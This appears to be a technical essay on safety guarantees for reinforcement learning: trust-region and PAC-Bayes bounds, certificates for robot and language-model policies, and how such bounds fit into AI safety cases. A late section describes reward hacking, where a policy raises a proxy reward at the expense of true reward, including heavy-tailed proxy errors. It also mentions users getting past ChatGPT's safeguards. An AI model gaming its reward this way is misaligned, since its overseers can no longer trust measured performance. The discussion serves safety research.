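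In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found an error in the theory of Soft-SPIBB, a popular extension that allows small changes where data are scarce. Its proof assumes that uncertainty grows only slightly from one step to the next. But if an action leads to many end states with equal probability, each end state has far fewer examples than the action itself. At γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method but concluded that its guarantee needs "huge amounts of data" to be useful.

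### The price of a tighter number

A test on data can give a bound that is useful for decisions because it measures the policy in the environment where it will run. The test needs either old data that cover the new policy's behavior or trials of the new policy, whose safety is in doubt. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of guarantees that hold with high probability, identifies coverage as the main constraint on learning from old data. If the old policy never visits states that matter to the new one, even unlimited data from the old policy can't show an improvement without further assumptions.

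The trust-region theorems apply before any trial, so they could give a bound where no test is possible. But they would need an ε that is valid for the states the old data don't cover.

A test also assumes that the environment stays the same. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) relaxes this assumption by testing a candidate policy's predicted future performance instead of its past average, so the result depends on the forecast.

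### Small steps followed by a test

Limiting the policy change can help the new policy pass the test, because a small change keeps the importance weights from becoming large. One version of High Confidence Policy Improvement mixes the candidate with the old policy, as conservative policy iteration does, but chooses the mixing weight by cross-validation on the training data. On mountain car, this cut the data the strict test needed from 900 episodes to 400. A bad mixing weight only makes the candidate more likely to fail the test, so the choice of weight needs no theoretical justification.

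*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also tests mixtures with the old policy, and reduces the variance further by combining importance weights with a model of the environment. In its experiment, the agent compares up to 40 combinations of mixing weight and data split and picks the one with the best confidence score. This makes better use of the data, but policies can again pass by luck.

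These combinations allow much larger steps than the trust-region theorems do. For episodes of 200 steps, a KL divergence of about 0.0017 in every state doubles the average squared weight. In the example with two actions, about 20,000 old episodes would then be enough to estimate the new policy's return to within 1% of the range at 95% confidence, using the normal approximation. At γ = 0.995, which has the same effective horizon, Proposition 1 requires a δ of about 10⁻⁹ to limit the loss to 1% if ε is 1. The test therefore supports a δ more than a million times larger, though only about a sixth of the 0.01 that CPO uses.

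Some later methods add a statistical test to ordinary policy updates. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies a t-test to data from the previous policy before it releases an update. This is reasonable for small changes, but the test can fail badly on costs when the importance weights vary widely, because episodes missing from the data make costs look too low. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a driving agent switches to a new policy only if a bootstrap lower limit on its return exceeds the estimated return of the current one. The paper describes the result as monotonic improvement, but each switch has its own chance of error, and the comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the current policy's estimate.

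Other work tries to make "no solution found" less common. *CSPI-MT* (2024) reports that a single candidate often fails when the data are noisy, so it tests several at once with limits that hold for all of them together. It covers only policies that compare a measurement with a cutoff. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a policy decline to decide in some cases, uses the old policy for those cases, and tests the combination. In all these methods, the guarantee comes from the test alone, and limiting how much the policy changes only helps produce candidates that are likely to pass.

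## The parallel dispute over generalization bounds

Supervised learning also had theorems that were correct but gave useless numbers. There, a network learns from labeled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object in each, and then labels new ones. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the network's error rate on new examples, calculated from the training data. For large networks, the classical bounds exceeded 100%. Since 2017, researchers have brought such limits below 100%, and in 2026 two papers applied the same approach to reinforcement learning. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

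### Error limits above 100%

Classical bounds depend on a network's capacity. The usual measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. If it exceeds the size of the training set, the network may be able to fit any labels, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on new examples. The bound on the gap between training error and true error grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of training examples.

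One of the networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) has 471,000 parameters, and the best known upper limit on its VC dimension is 26 million. It was trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The square root of the ratio of the VC limit to the number of training images is about 22, which corresponds to an error of 2,200%. Much smaller networks have the same problem, since a first layer of only 72 units already has 56,448 weights, more than the number of images.

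A sharper analysis of capacity could not have solved this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Networks trained with unchanged settings still fitted the labels perfectly, but they were wrong on 90% of new images, as often as random guessing. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the training method must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error, because the same design and method can produce one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states the remaining puzzle that the learning algorithm generalizes well on real labels even though it does not have a simple class of models.

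The pit example plays the same role for trust-region theorems. The surrogate fails in that environment, so any theorem that covers every environment has to allow for this failure.

### Measuring the trained network

A PAC-Bayes bound uses information about the network that training actually produced. It applies to a randomized network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. Before seeing the data, the user fixes another distribution P, called the prior. With probability at least 1−p, the following holds for every Q at once:

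kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/p)]/(n−1)

The left side is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are Q's error rate on the n training examples and its error rate on new examples. Q may depend on the data in any way, but the bound loosens as Q moves away from P. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy started from an ordinary trained network and replaced each weight with a normal distribution. They centered the prior on the network's random initial weights, then adjusted the means and widths in Q to minimize the bound. Wide distributions lower the KL divergence but raise the training error if the network is sensitive to its exact weights. The method therefore works when many nearby networks perform almost as well as the trained one.

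For the network with 471,000 parameters, Q had a training error of 2.8% and a KL divergence of 5,144 from P. With p = 0.025, the right side of the inequality is (5,144 + 15)/54,999, or 0.094. The bound on the true error is 16.1%, the largest value whose divergence from 2.8% is at most 0.094. Pinsker's inequality would give a looser bound of 24.5%.

The table shows four of the seven networks that Dziugaite and Roy tested. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9.

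| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL(Q‖P) | Error limit | Test error of Q | Test error of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 × 600 units | 1.2 million | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 × 1,200 units | 2.4 million | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 × 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The bound is vacuous for the network that memorized random labels but not for the networks that learned something. No capacity bound can make this distinction, because the first and last networks have practically the same design.

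### Compression, from images to language models

A second way to measure a trained network is to compress it. At most 2^C models have a description of exactly C bits, so if a short description is enough to specify the network, training has effectively chosen from a small set, and a good fit is less likely to be luck. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior that favors short descriptions. Each bit then adds about 0.69 to the KL term, so the KL term of 5,144 in the first row of the table corresponds to less than a kilobyte.

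Zhou and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous limit on error for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their limit was 96.5%, whereas random guessing gives an error of 99.9%. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 94.1% by shrinking the description of the network from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes. The same paper reduced the limit for MNIST from 46% to 11.55% with a description of 0.38 kilobytes. The ImageNet limits are non-vacuous, but it is hard to think of a decision that would depend on them.

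Language models add a difficulty because the words in a document are not independent. A bound can treat whole documents as the examples instead, but then there are far fewer examples than model parameters. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds of this kind, but only by compressing models more than a hundredfold. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that this compression "cripples model performance".

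Finzi and colleagues instead bound the loss per token. In their example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits of storage per parameter, the training loss is about 2 nats per token. That is the uncertainty of a choice among 7 equally likely tokens. The bound adds about 1.8 nats, which raises the number to 45. Random guessing would be a choice among all 50,000, so the bound excludes most of the range. The theory also predicts that the generalization gap shrinks as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion.

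This bound limits the loss we would see if we kept every context in the training data and drew the next token again. It does not cover new documents with new contexts. The surrogate in trust-region methods has the same restriction, since it evaluates the new policy's actions in states that the old policy visited.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a bound should at least move in the same direction as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this on MNIST with bounds based on the size of a network's weights. With ten times as many training images, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. The weights move further from their starting values with more examples to fit, and in these bounds that extra distance outweighs the benefit of more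 data. The problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

PAC-Bayes bounds can also rank networks wrongly. Of the three original networks in the table above that were trained on true labels, the one with the highest test error (1.8%) has the tightest bound, so choosing by bound would select it over the one with the lowest error (1.3%). However, the bounds apply to randomized versions of these networks, whose errors are too similar for a fair test of the ranking.

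Nagarajan and Kolter also argue that the main proof technique has a built-in limitation. Uniform convergence bounds the gap between training error and true error for a whole set of networks at once, on almost every possible training set. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier that learns from examples with a small signal and a lot of random noise. The classifier's score for an example is positive when it chooses the correct label:

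- For a training example, the signal contributes 4 and the memorized noise about 32, so the score is about 36.
- For a new example, the noise is unrelated to anything in memory and contributes almost nothing. The score is about 4, which is still correct.
- For a training example with its noise reversed, the score is about −28, which is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example gives a dataset that is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this combination of classifier and dataset, so it allows an error gap of nearly 100% even though every classifier in the set has a tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that PAC-Bayes bounds on these classifiers are nearly vacuous too. They find the same effect in an ordinary neural network trained to tell apart points on two spheres.

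The CPO proof gives a loose bound for a similar reason. It uses Hölder's inequality, which bounds the error as if visits changed most in the states with the worst advantages, just as uniform convergence pairs each classifier with its worst dataset.

The counterexample does not cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that uniform convergence can be necessary for a problem to be learnable in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one kind of data. Deleting the noise weights leaves a small, accurate classifier with a non-vacuous bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and randomization may give good bounds because they likewise remove whatever the network has memorized.

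That leads to another objection, which is that such a bound applies to the modified network, not the one people use. In the counterexample, no bound on the smaller classifier can extend to the original. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) tries to extend such bounds to the original network when it is compressible. Dziugaite and Roy accept that extending a bound from a randomized network to an ordinary one may require additional structure.

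The most practical objection to these bounds is that testing on held-out examples gives a much tighter one. For Dziugaite and Roy's networks, held-out images gave an upper limit of around 3%, compared with 16–22% from PAC-Bayes. Zhou and colleagues reply that the purpose of such bounds is "not to quantify the actual generalization error" but to give evidence that a property, in their case compressibility, matters for generalization. The random-label results support this, since Zhou and colleagues found that networks compress less well the more they overfit. A loose bound can therefore help explain generalization, but a held-out test, when one is available, is a better basis for deciding whether to use a network.

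### A certificate for robot policies

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, apply PAC-Bayes to simulated robots. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, adds a certificate to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used learning method. Every 20,000 steps, it runs the current policy for 100 episodes of 500 steps. It uses part of these data to adjust a normal distribution Q over the policy's parameters, and the rest to calculate a lower limit on the average return of policies drawn from Q. For long episodes, the limit is

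average return ≥ estimated return − R√(M[KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/p)]/[n(1−γ²)])

R is the largest reward per step, n is the number of episodes, and M measures how many steps it takes for the influence of the system's earlier state to fade. The effective horizon enters the bound only through a square root. Zitouni and colleagues state that the data requirement of an earlier PAC-Bayes bound for reinforcement learning grew as 1/(1−γ)⁴, whereas theirs grows as 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 million and 100.

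The table shows how much the formula subtracts from the estimated return at their settings (γ = 0.99 and 90% confidence), if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all 100 episodes count. The largest possible return is 99.3.

| M | KL(Q‖P) = 0 | KL(Q‖P) = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 71.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 227 |

Most of these values are non-vacuous for a policy with a high return, but M is again an unknown mixing constant. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly rewards and state measurements lose their correlation over time, and keep the largest estimate so far. They also tried fixed values from 1 to 1,000, although M is never below 4 by the theorem's definition. If a robot falls and can't get up, the fall affects its state until the episode ends, and M could be as high as 2,000. Data in which the robot never falls would not reveal this.

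The proof also has a gap. The episodes come from the current policy, so the algorithm must reweight them to evaluate other policies in Q. The theorem assumes that changing one step of an episode changes its weighted return by at most that step's discounted reward. This is correct without weights, but an importance weight is a product over the whole episode, so one different action can rescale every reward in it. Clipping the weights limits the weighted return but doesn't make the assumption true.

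In experiments on four simulated robots, the certified return rose during training and stayed below the estimated return. The gap between them widened when performance fluctuated. PB-SAC learned about as well as ordinary SAC. Zitouni and colleagues present these results as curves without a table, so it is hard to judge how tight the certificates were.

The certificate covers the average return of a random policy from Q, in the same simulator, when it is calculated. It does not cover any single policy or the next update. Zitouni and colleagues also distinguish their goal, a reliable estimate of performance, from safety in the sense of avoiding obstacles. A simpler test could give the same kind of certificate. Q is fixed before the algorithm uses the second part of the data, so 100 new episodes with policies drawn from Q would give a Hoeffding margin of about 11, without M, a KL term or importance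 weights.

### A certificate for fine-tuned language models

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter language model after reinforcement learning. They ask whether the model would do as well on new prompts as on the training prompts. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

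The bound needs a short description of what the model learned. The base model existed before training, so only the changes count. Zhu and colleagues keep these small in three steps:

1. They train a "teacher" in the usual way, with no limit on the size of its description.
2. They train a "student" to imitate the teacher on the student's own responses. The student can adjust only 3,984 numbers.
3. They round each of these numbers to one of five values and compress the result.

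The finished description takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the final student and its measured accuracy.

Random sampling of tokens is a further complication. Zhu and colleagues handle it by drawing the random numbers in advance, which makes each response a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the student. The TRPO proof uses a similar device when it runs two policies with the same random numbers. With C bits, n training prompts and k responses to each, the result is

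true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k)√([C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/p)]/(2n))

Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts, with 64 responses each, because measuring it on every prompt would take a lot of compute. Sampling adds about 2.2 percentage points to the penalty. The last column shows the total at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training prompts | Description in bits | Total penalty in percentage points |
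|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These values agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the bound. In all four tasks, the bound was also 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so it could justify replacing the base model with the student.

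The certificate applies to the compressed student, on prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. The teacher has no certificate, so deploying a certified model means accepting the student's lower accuracy, which was 84–97% of the teacher's. The proof also treats the base model as independent of the training prompts, which isn't strictly true if the base model's original training data included some of these public problems.

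A held-out test would again be tighter. Another theorem in the paper covers prompts not used in training and has no term for the description length. With 4,096 such prompts and 64 responses each, the penalty is 2.4 points. Setting aside this many mathematics prompts would use less than 1% of the data, and the result would also apply to the teacher. The compression bound covers every possible student at once, so trying many of them doesn't weaken it. But even testing 1,000 models on the same held-out prompts would raise the penalty to only 4.0 points, provided nobody used the results to design further models.

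The held-out theorem also applies to a new kind of task, if labeled examples are available. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the three tasks it had not trained on. All twelve bounds were non-vacuous, and nine were above the base model's accuracy.

### What trust-region bounds could measure

Generalization bounds became non-vacuous when researchers replaced worst-case capacity with a quantity measured on the trained network. The table compares the two kinds of bound on this and other points.

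| | Generalization bounds | Trust-region bounds |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Error on training data and on new data | Returns of the old and new policies |
| Main source of error | Luck in a finite sample | A change in the visited states |
| Effect of more data | The penalty shrinks | The penalty stays the same |
| Distance they use | From a fixed prior to the trained model | From the old policy to the new one |
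| Can data replace the worst case? | Yes, through description length or KL divergence | Only in part, since ε covers unvisited states |
| Independent check | Held-out examples | Running the new policy |

Some trust-region quantities are easy to measure, such as the average total variation distance between the two policies, which is at most 0.071 at δ = 0.01. If the measured value were half of that, CPO's possible excess cost would fall from 5,629ε_C to about 2,800ε_C, but this helps little while ε_C is unknown.

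To remove ε_C, we would need to replace a maximum over states with an average. Suppose the new policy visits no state more than twice as often as the old one. The expected cost can then rise by at most 2/(1−γ) times the average of Ā over the old data, where Ā now refers to costs and negative values count as zero. If this average is 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the cost can rise by at most 4. Proposition 2 allows an excess of 563 even if ε_C is only 0.1.

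This bound would often be useful, but the factor of 2 is an assumption about states that the new policy has not yet visited. Steier calls a measure of this kind the concentrability coefficient. It is infinite if the new policy reaches any state that the old one never does. In the locked-gate example, the old policy never reaches a state where the gate is unlocked, so the coefficient is infinite for every α above zero, and we could not detect this from the old data.

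For language models, the KL divergence between complete responses is a better candidate, because it limits the loss without taking a maximum over contexts. It has a similar form to the KL term in PAC-Bayes, but PAC-Bayes divides the divergence by the number of examples, so a divergence of 5,144 is tolerable with 55,000 images. The trust-region bound has no such division, and Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous at a divergence of 2, however many responses we collect.

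### Where the comparison breaks down

Changing a policy changes the states it will meet, so data from the old policy can't serve as a held-out sample for ε. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a new classifier doesn't change which images people will show it.

Both reinforcement learning certificates avoid this problem because they require running the new policy, or one close to it, first. Zhu and colleagues have a further advantage because their prompts come from a fixed collection that the model can't influence. The model influences only what happens within a response, and Zhu and colleagues can generate as many responses as they like. Their theorem extends to tasks with several turns if the tools respond predictably, but they exclude live tools whose behavior changes after training.

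The two kinds of guarantee therefore apply at different times. The language model's certificate can inform the decision whether to deploy the model, after it has answered 4,096 prompts 64 times each in a setting where wrong answers do no harm. A trust-region bound is supposed to inform the earlier decision whether to run an updated policy at all.

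## What a loose guarantee can contribute to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A trust-region theorem could serve as evidence in such a case. To see how much it contributes, we can ask whether the argument would be weaker without it. (Figures without a named source in this section are own calculations.)

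### A vacuous bound as a premise

Suppose a company wants to update the policy of a warehouse robot. Each step in which the robot comes too close to a person costs 1, and all other steps cost 0. CPO keeps the surrogate cost within d = 10, and the company's safety board accepts an update only if the expected discounted cost is at most 12. With γ = 0.995, δ = 0.01 and the ε_C of 0.7 from the earlier example at the edge of the safe area, Proposition 2 limits the cost to 3,990. The argument would then be:

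1. The theorem is correct, and the update meets its conditions.
2. The expected cost is therefore at most 3,990.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most 12.

The third line doesn't follow from the second. The second line is also uninformative, because no policy can have a cost above 200, even one that drives at people in the warehouse. The bound holds for safe and dangerous updates alike, so it can't help the board tell them apart. If the board thought the update had a 70% chance of meeting the threshold before reading the theorem, it should still think so afterwards.

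A bound of 150 would be non-vacuous, because it would guarantee that the robot spends at most three-quarters of its discounted time too close to people. That guarantee might matter if a separate speed limiter made close contact less dangerous, but it wouldn't support the claim that the cost is at most 12.

Including a vacuous theorem can make a safety case worse. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision without testing it. A reader who sees "worst-case violation bound" but not the number 3,990 may well think the theorem supports the update.

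Even a tight bound would be only one part of a safety argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. If a proof made one of the seven certain, they would still need to be 99.1% confident in each of the other six.

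Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might ease this requirement. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. A loose bound can't serve as the second argument, because it supports a different and weaker claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists formal methods among seven families of evidence. It judges such evidence by whether the proof is sound, whether the verified model matches the real system, and whether a reviewer can trace the assumptions. CPO's theorem meets the first criterion but has trouble meeting the second, since the program uses estimated advantages and ε_C is unknown. A vacuous bound could meet all three, so a reviewer also has to compare the bound's value with the threshold.

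### Weaker uses of the theorem

The theorem may be more useful in other parts of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, because an aircraft's safety comes from design decisions and not just from tests without a crash. One such decision is which quantity to limit during training. The CPO theorem gives a reason to limit the average divergence between successive policies, and the experiments with TRPO and TROLL give some evidence that this works. A developer can cite both to explain the design, but needs separate evidence for the value of δ.

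The formula also shows that, if ε_C stays the same, quartering δ halves the excess cost the bound allows, and doubling the effective horizon roughly quadruples it. The true cost can change at a different rate. In the locked-gate example, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 raised it about 30-fold and the bound about 100-fold. If the robot could always recover from a deviation within one step, a longer horizon would matter much less. A developer who doubles the horizon therefore has good reason to repeat the safety tests, but can't calculate the new risk from the old one.

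The theorem's most valuable contribution is probably a list of conditions to check. Any of them could be false, and Barrett and colleagues recommend searching systematically for such doubts, which they call defeaters. For the warehouse robot, the defeaters include errors in the estimated advantages, updates that can't meet the cost limit, and large policy changes in rarely visited states. A tester could check for the last of these by placing the simulated robot somewhere it never went under the old policy, such as behind a gate it never unlocked. However, the list covers only ways the theorem can fail to apply, so it omits problems such as worn brakes or a badly chosen cost.

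The theorem also proves that some step size is safe whenever the surrogate predicts an improvement. A policy can therefore, in principle, learn without its performance ever dropping. This result can motivate a procedure that keeps halving the step until the new policy passes a test on data. It doesn't establish whether the program's actual step is safe, because that step can be thousands of times longer than the certified one. It isn't a reason to prefer TRPO to other algorithms either, because any method that follows the exact gradient of a smooth return also has a safe step size.

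### Average costs and rare catastrophes

Suppose a much better theorem limited the warehouse robot's expected cost to 12. The cost function still assigns the same cost to a near miss and a fatal collision, so the board might raise the cost of a fatal collision to 10,000. Ignoring discounting, an expected cost of 12 would then allow about one fatal collision per 833 episodes. A fleet that runs 1,000 episodes a day could kill someone almost every day while staying within the bound.

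Using realistic costs for severe accidents also loosens the CPO bound. Suppose a sudden swerve in some state has a 1% chance of causing a fatal collision, which adds 100 to the expected cost. An update that raises the probability of this swerve by 0.07 has an ε_C of at least 7, and the bound then allows an excess cost of about 39,800.

Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability of one would make the expected harm infinite. British safety regulation uses a different standard, which requires developers to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They can stop when the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

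To limit the probability of a high cost instead of its average, Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a cost with average μ and variance σ² can exceed its average by λ or more:

Pr(cost ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²)

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and no bound that uses only the average and the variance can be tighter. With this bound, guaranteeing that at most 2% of episodes exceed a cost limit requires the average cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 would be enough.

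Assuming that costs were normally distributed would have been a serious mistake in two of the tasks that Tangri and Calliess tested. In one, a four-legged robot has to run without using too much battery power, and in the other, a robot has to avoid hazards on its way to a target. The average costs were about 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limits. Under a normal distribution, violations would be on the order of one in a billion and one in ten million episodes. The actual rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher.

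The table compares the method with a version of CPO that limits the same probability by counting violations. The target was a violation rate of at most 2%, and each result comes from the second half of 30 training runs.

| Task | Violations, CPO | Violations, Cantelli | Runs within target, CPO | Runs within target, Cantelli | Return, CPO | Return, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery use | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% | 203 | 81 |
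| Hazards | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 87% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Frozen lake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The Cantelli method was much safer, but the two robots earned less than half as much reward with it. None of the final policies in either robot task met the Cantelli condition, so the inequality doesn't guarantee the low violation rates measured there.

The method is also unsuitable for very rare catastrophes. To guarantee at most one violation in a million episodes, the average cost would have to be 1,000 standard deviations below the limit. The method also treats a cost just above the limit the same as one a thousand times higher.

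### When the cost function is wrong

A bound on the measured cost can also hold while the real harm grows. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

Limits on policy change can help with this problem. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward, or proxy, at the expense of the true reward. They assume that the two rewards have a positive correlation r under a reference policy. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, then

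true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1−r²)χ²)]

χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It is the average squared ratio of new to old visits, minus 1. To derive the bound, we can split the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the policy change raises the remainder by as much as χ² allows.

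For r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. For r = 0.3 and the same χ², that proxy gain allows a true loss of up to 0.26. This bound is still non-vacuous, since χ² alone would allow a loss of 0.5. But χ² also limits the proxy gain to 0.5, so at r = 0.3 only proxy gains between 0.48 and 0.5 guarantee an improvement.

This bound has no maximum over states, which is an advantage over the CPO theorem. However, χ² depends on the states the new policy will visit, so we can't measure it for a robot before running the policy. We also have to measure r by comparing the proxy with the true reward on a sample. In four settings, including language-model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing χ² reduced reward hacking more than the usual penalty on the KL divergence between action distributions.

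*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy without being any better than the reference policy.

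Suppose one in a trillion of a language model's responses mistakenly receives a proxy reward of one million. A new policy that gives such responses 0.1% of the time raises average proxy reward by 1,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average falls by at most 0.001, so the policy does little harm, but the measured gain is meaningless. If each of these responses instead causes one million units of harm, expected harm rises by 1,000. The χ² divergence is about one million, so a limit on χ² would block the change.

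Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, the case where their results are more reassuring. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

### Guaranteed safety and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees to be central to the safety case for high-risk AI systems. In their approach, a world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves how reliably the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, especially when adversaries are looking for weaknesses. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges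 built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantee, and places any sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. A proof that this probability is at most 100% would technically qualify. But the paper's definition of guaranteed safety also requires the system to meet a specification based on acceptable risk, and a vacuous bound can't show that the system does.

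A separate scale for world models gives the highest level to guarantees that hold in every possible world. The trust-region theorems come close to that level because they cover every environment with a given ε, but this generality also makes them very loose. A more specific world model could give a tighter bound, but the model might be wrong.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on threat modeling, which means working out directly what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

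A small mismatch between model and reality can matter over a long horizon. Suppose the warehouse robot incurs no cost in its training simulator, but at each step in the real warehouse it has a 0.1% chance of entering a position where every later step costs 1. At γ = 0.995, its expected cost is then 33, almost three times the board's threshold, even if every theorem about the simulator is correct. The system can also change after certification. Lee and colleagues note that AI applications often depend on outside companies' models, which can change without notice.

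*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by arguing that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that can really happen. For example, the prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 can be correct without giving the exact temperature. This is a fair reply, but the CPO bound already has this property, and so does the prediction that the temperature will stay below 5,000. The hard part is finding a model that is both correct and precise enough to support a decision. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience, and cites early work in which researchers could measure the models' errors.

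The same defense suggests verifying a system for only a short time ahead, which suits trust-region bounds better. In one design, a program checks that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system to safety after the next few steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most δ in every state, the true cost over n steps without discounting exceeds the surrogate by at most

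δn(n²−1)/6

The table shows this limit for δ = 0.01.

| Steps | Largest possible cost | Possible excess over the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.65 |
| 25 | 25 | 26 |
| 50 | 50 | 208 |

The formula needs no estimate of ε_C because the range of costs over a few steps is small enough to use instead. The bound could inform a decision over two or five steps, but it is vacuous by 25 steps. It also requires a KL limit in every state, whereas CPO limits only the average across states. Most of the safety argument would then depend on the backup controller. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can cover only some modules of a system, and a simple backup controller would be a good candidate.

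Progress in AI is making proofs easier to obtain. In November 2025, the British research funder ARIA announced that its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple directed, would no longer fund a team to develop specialized AI for this purpose. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. The program turned to a broader set of mathematical tools, and its leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. But making proofs easier to obtain will not improve the trust-region theorems much, because they have already been proved and the worst-case environments leave almost no room for better constants.

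### Arguments that don't depend on worst-case constants

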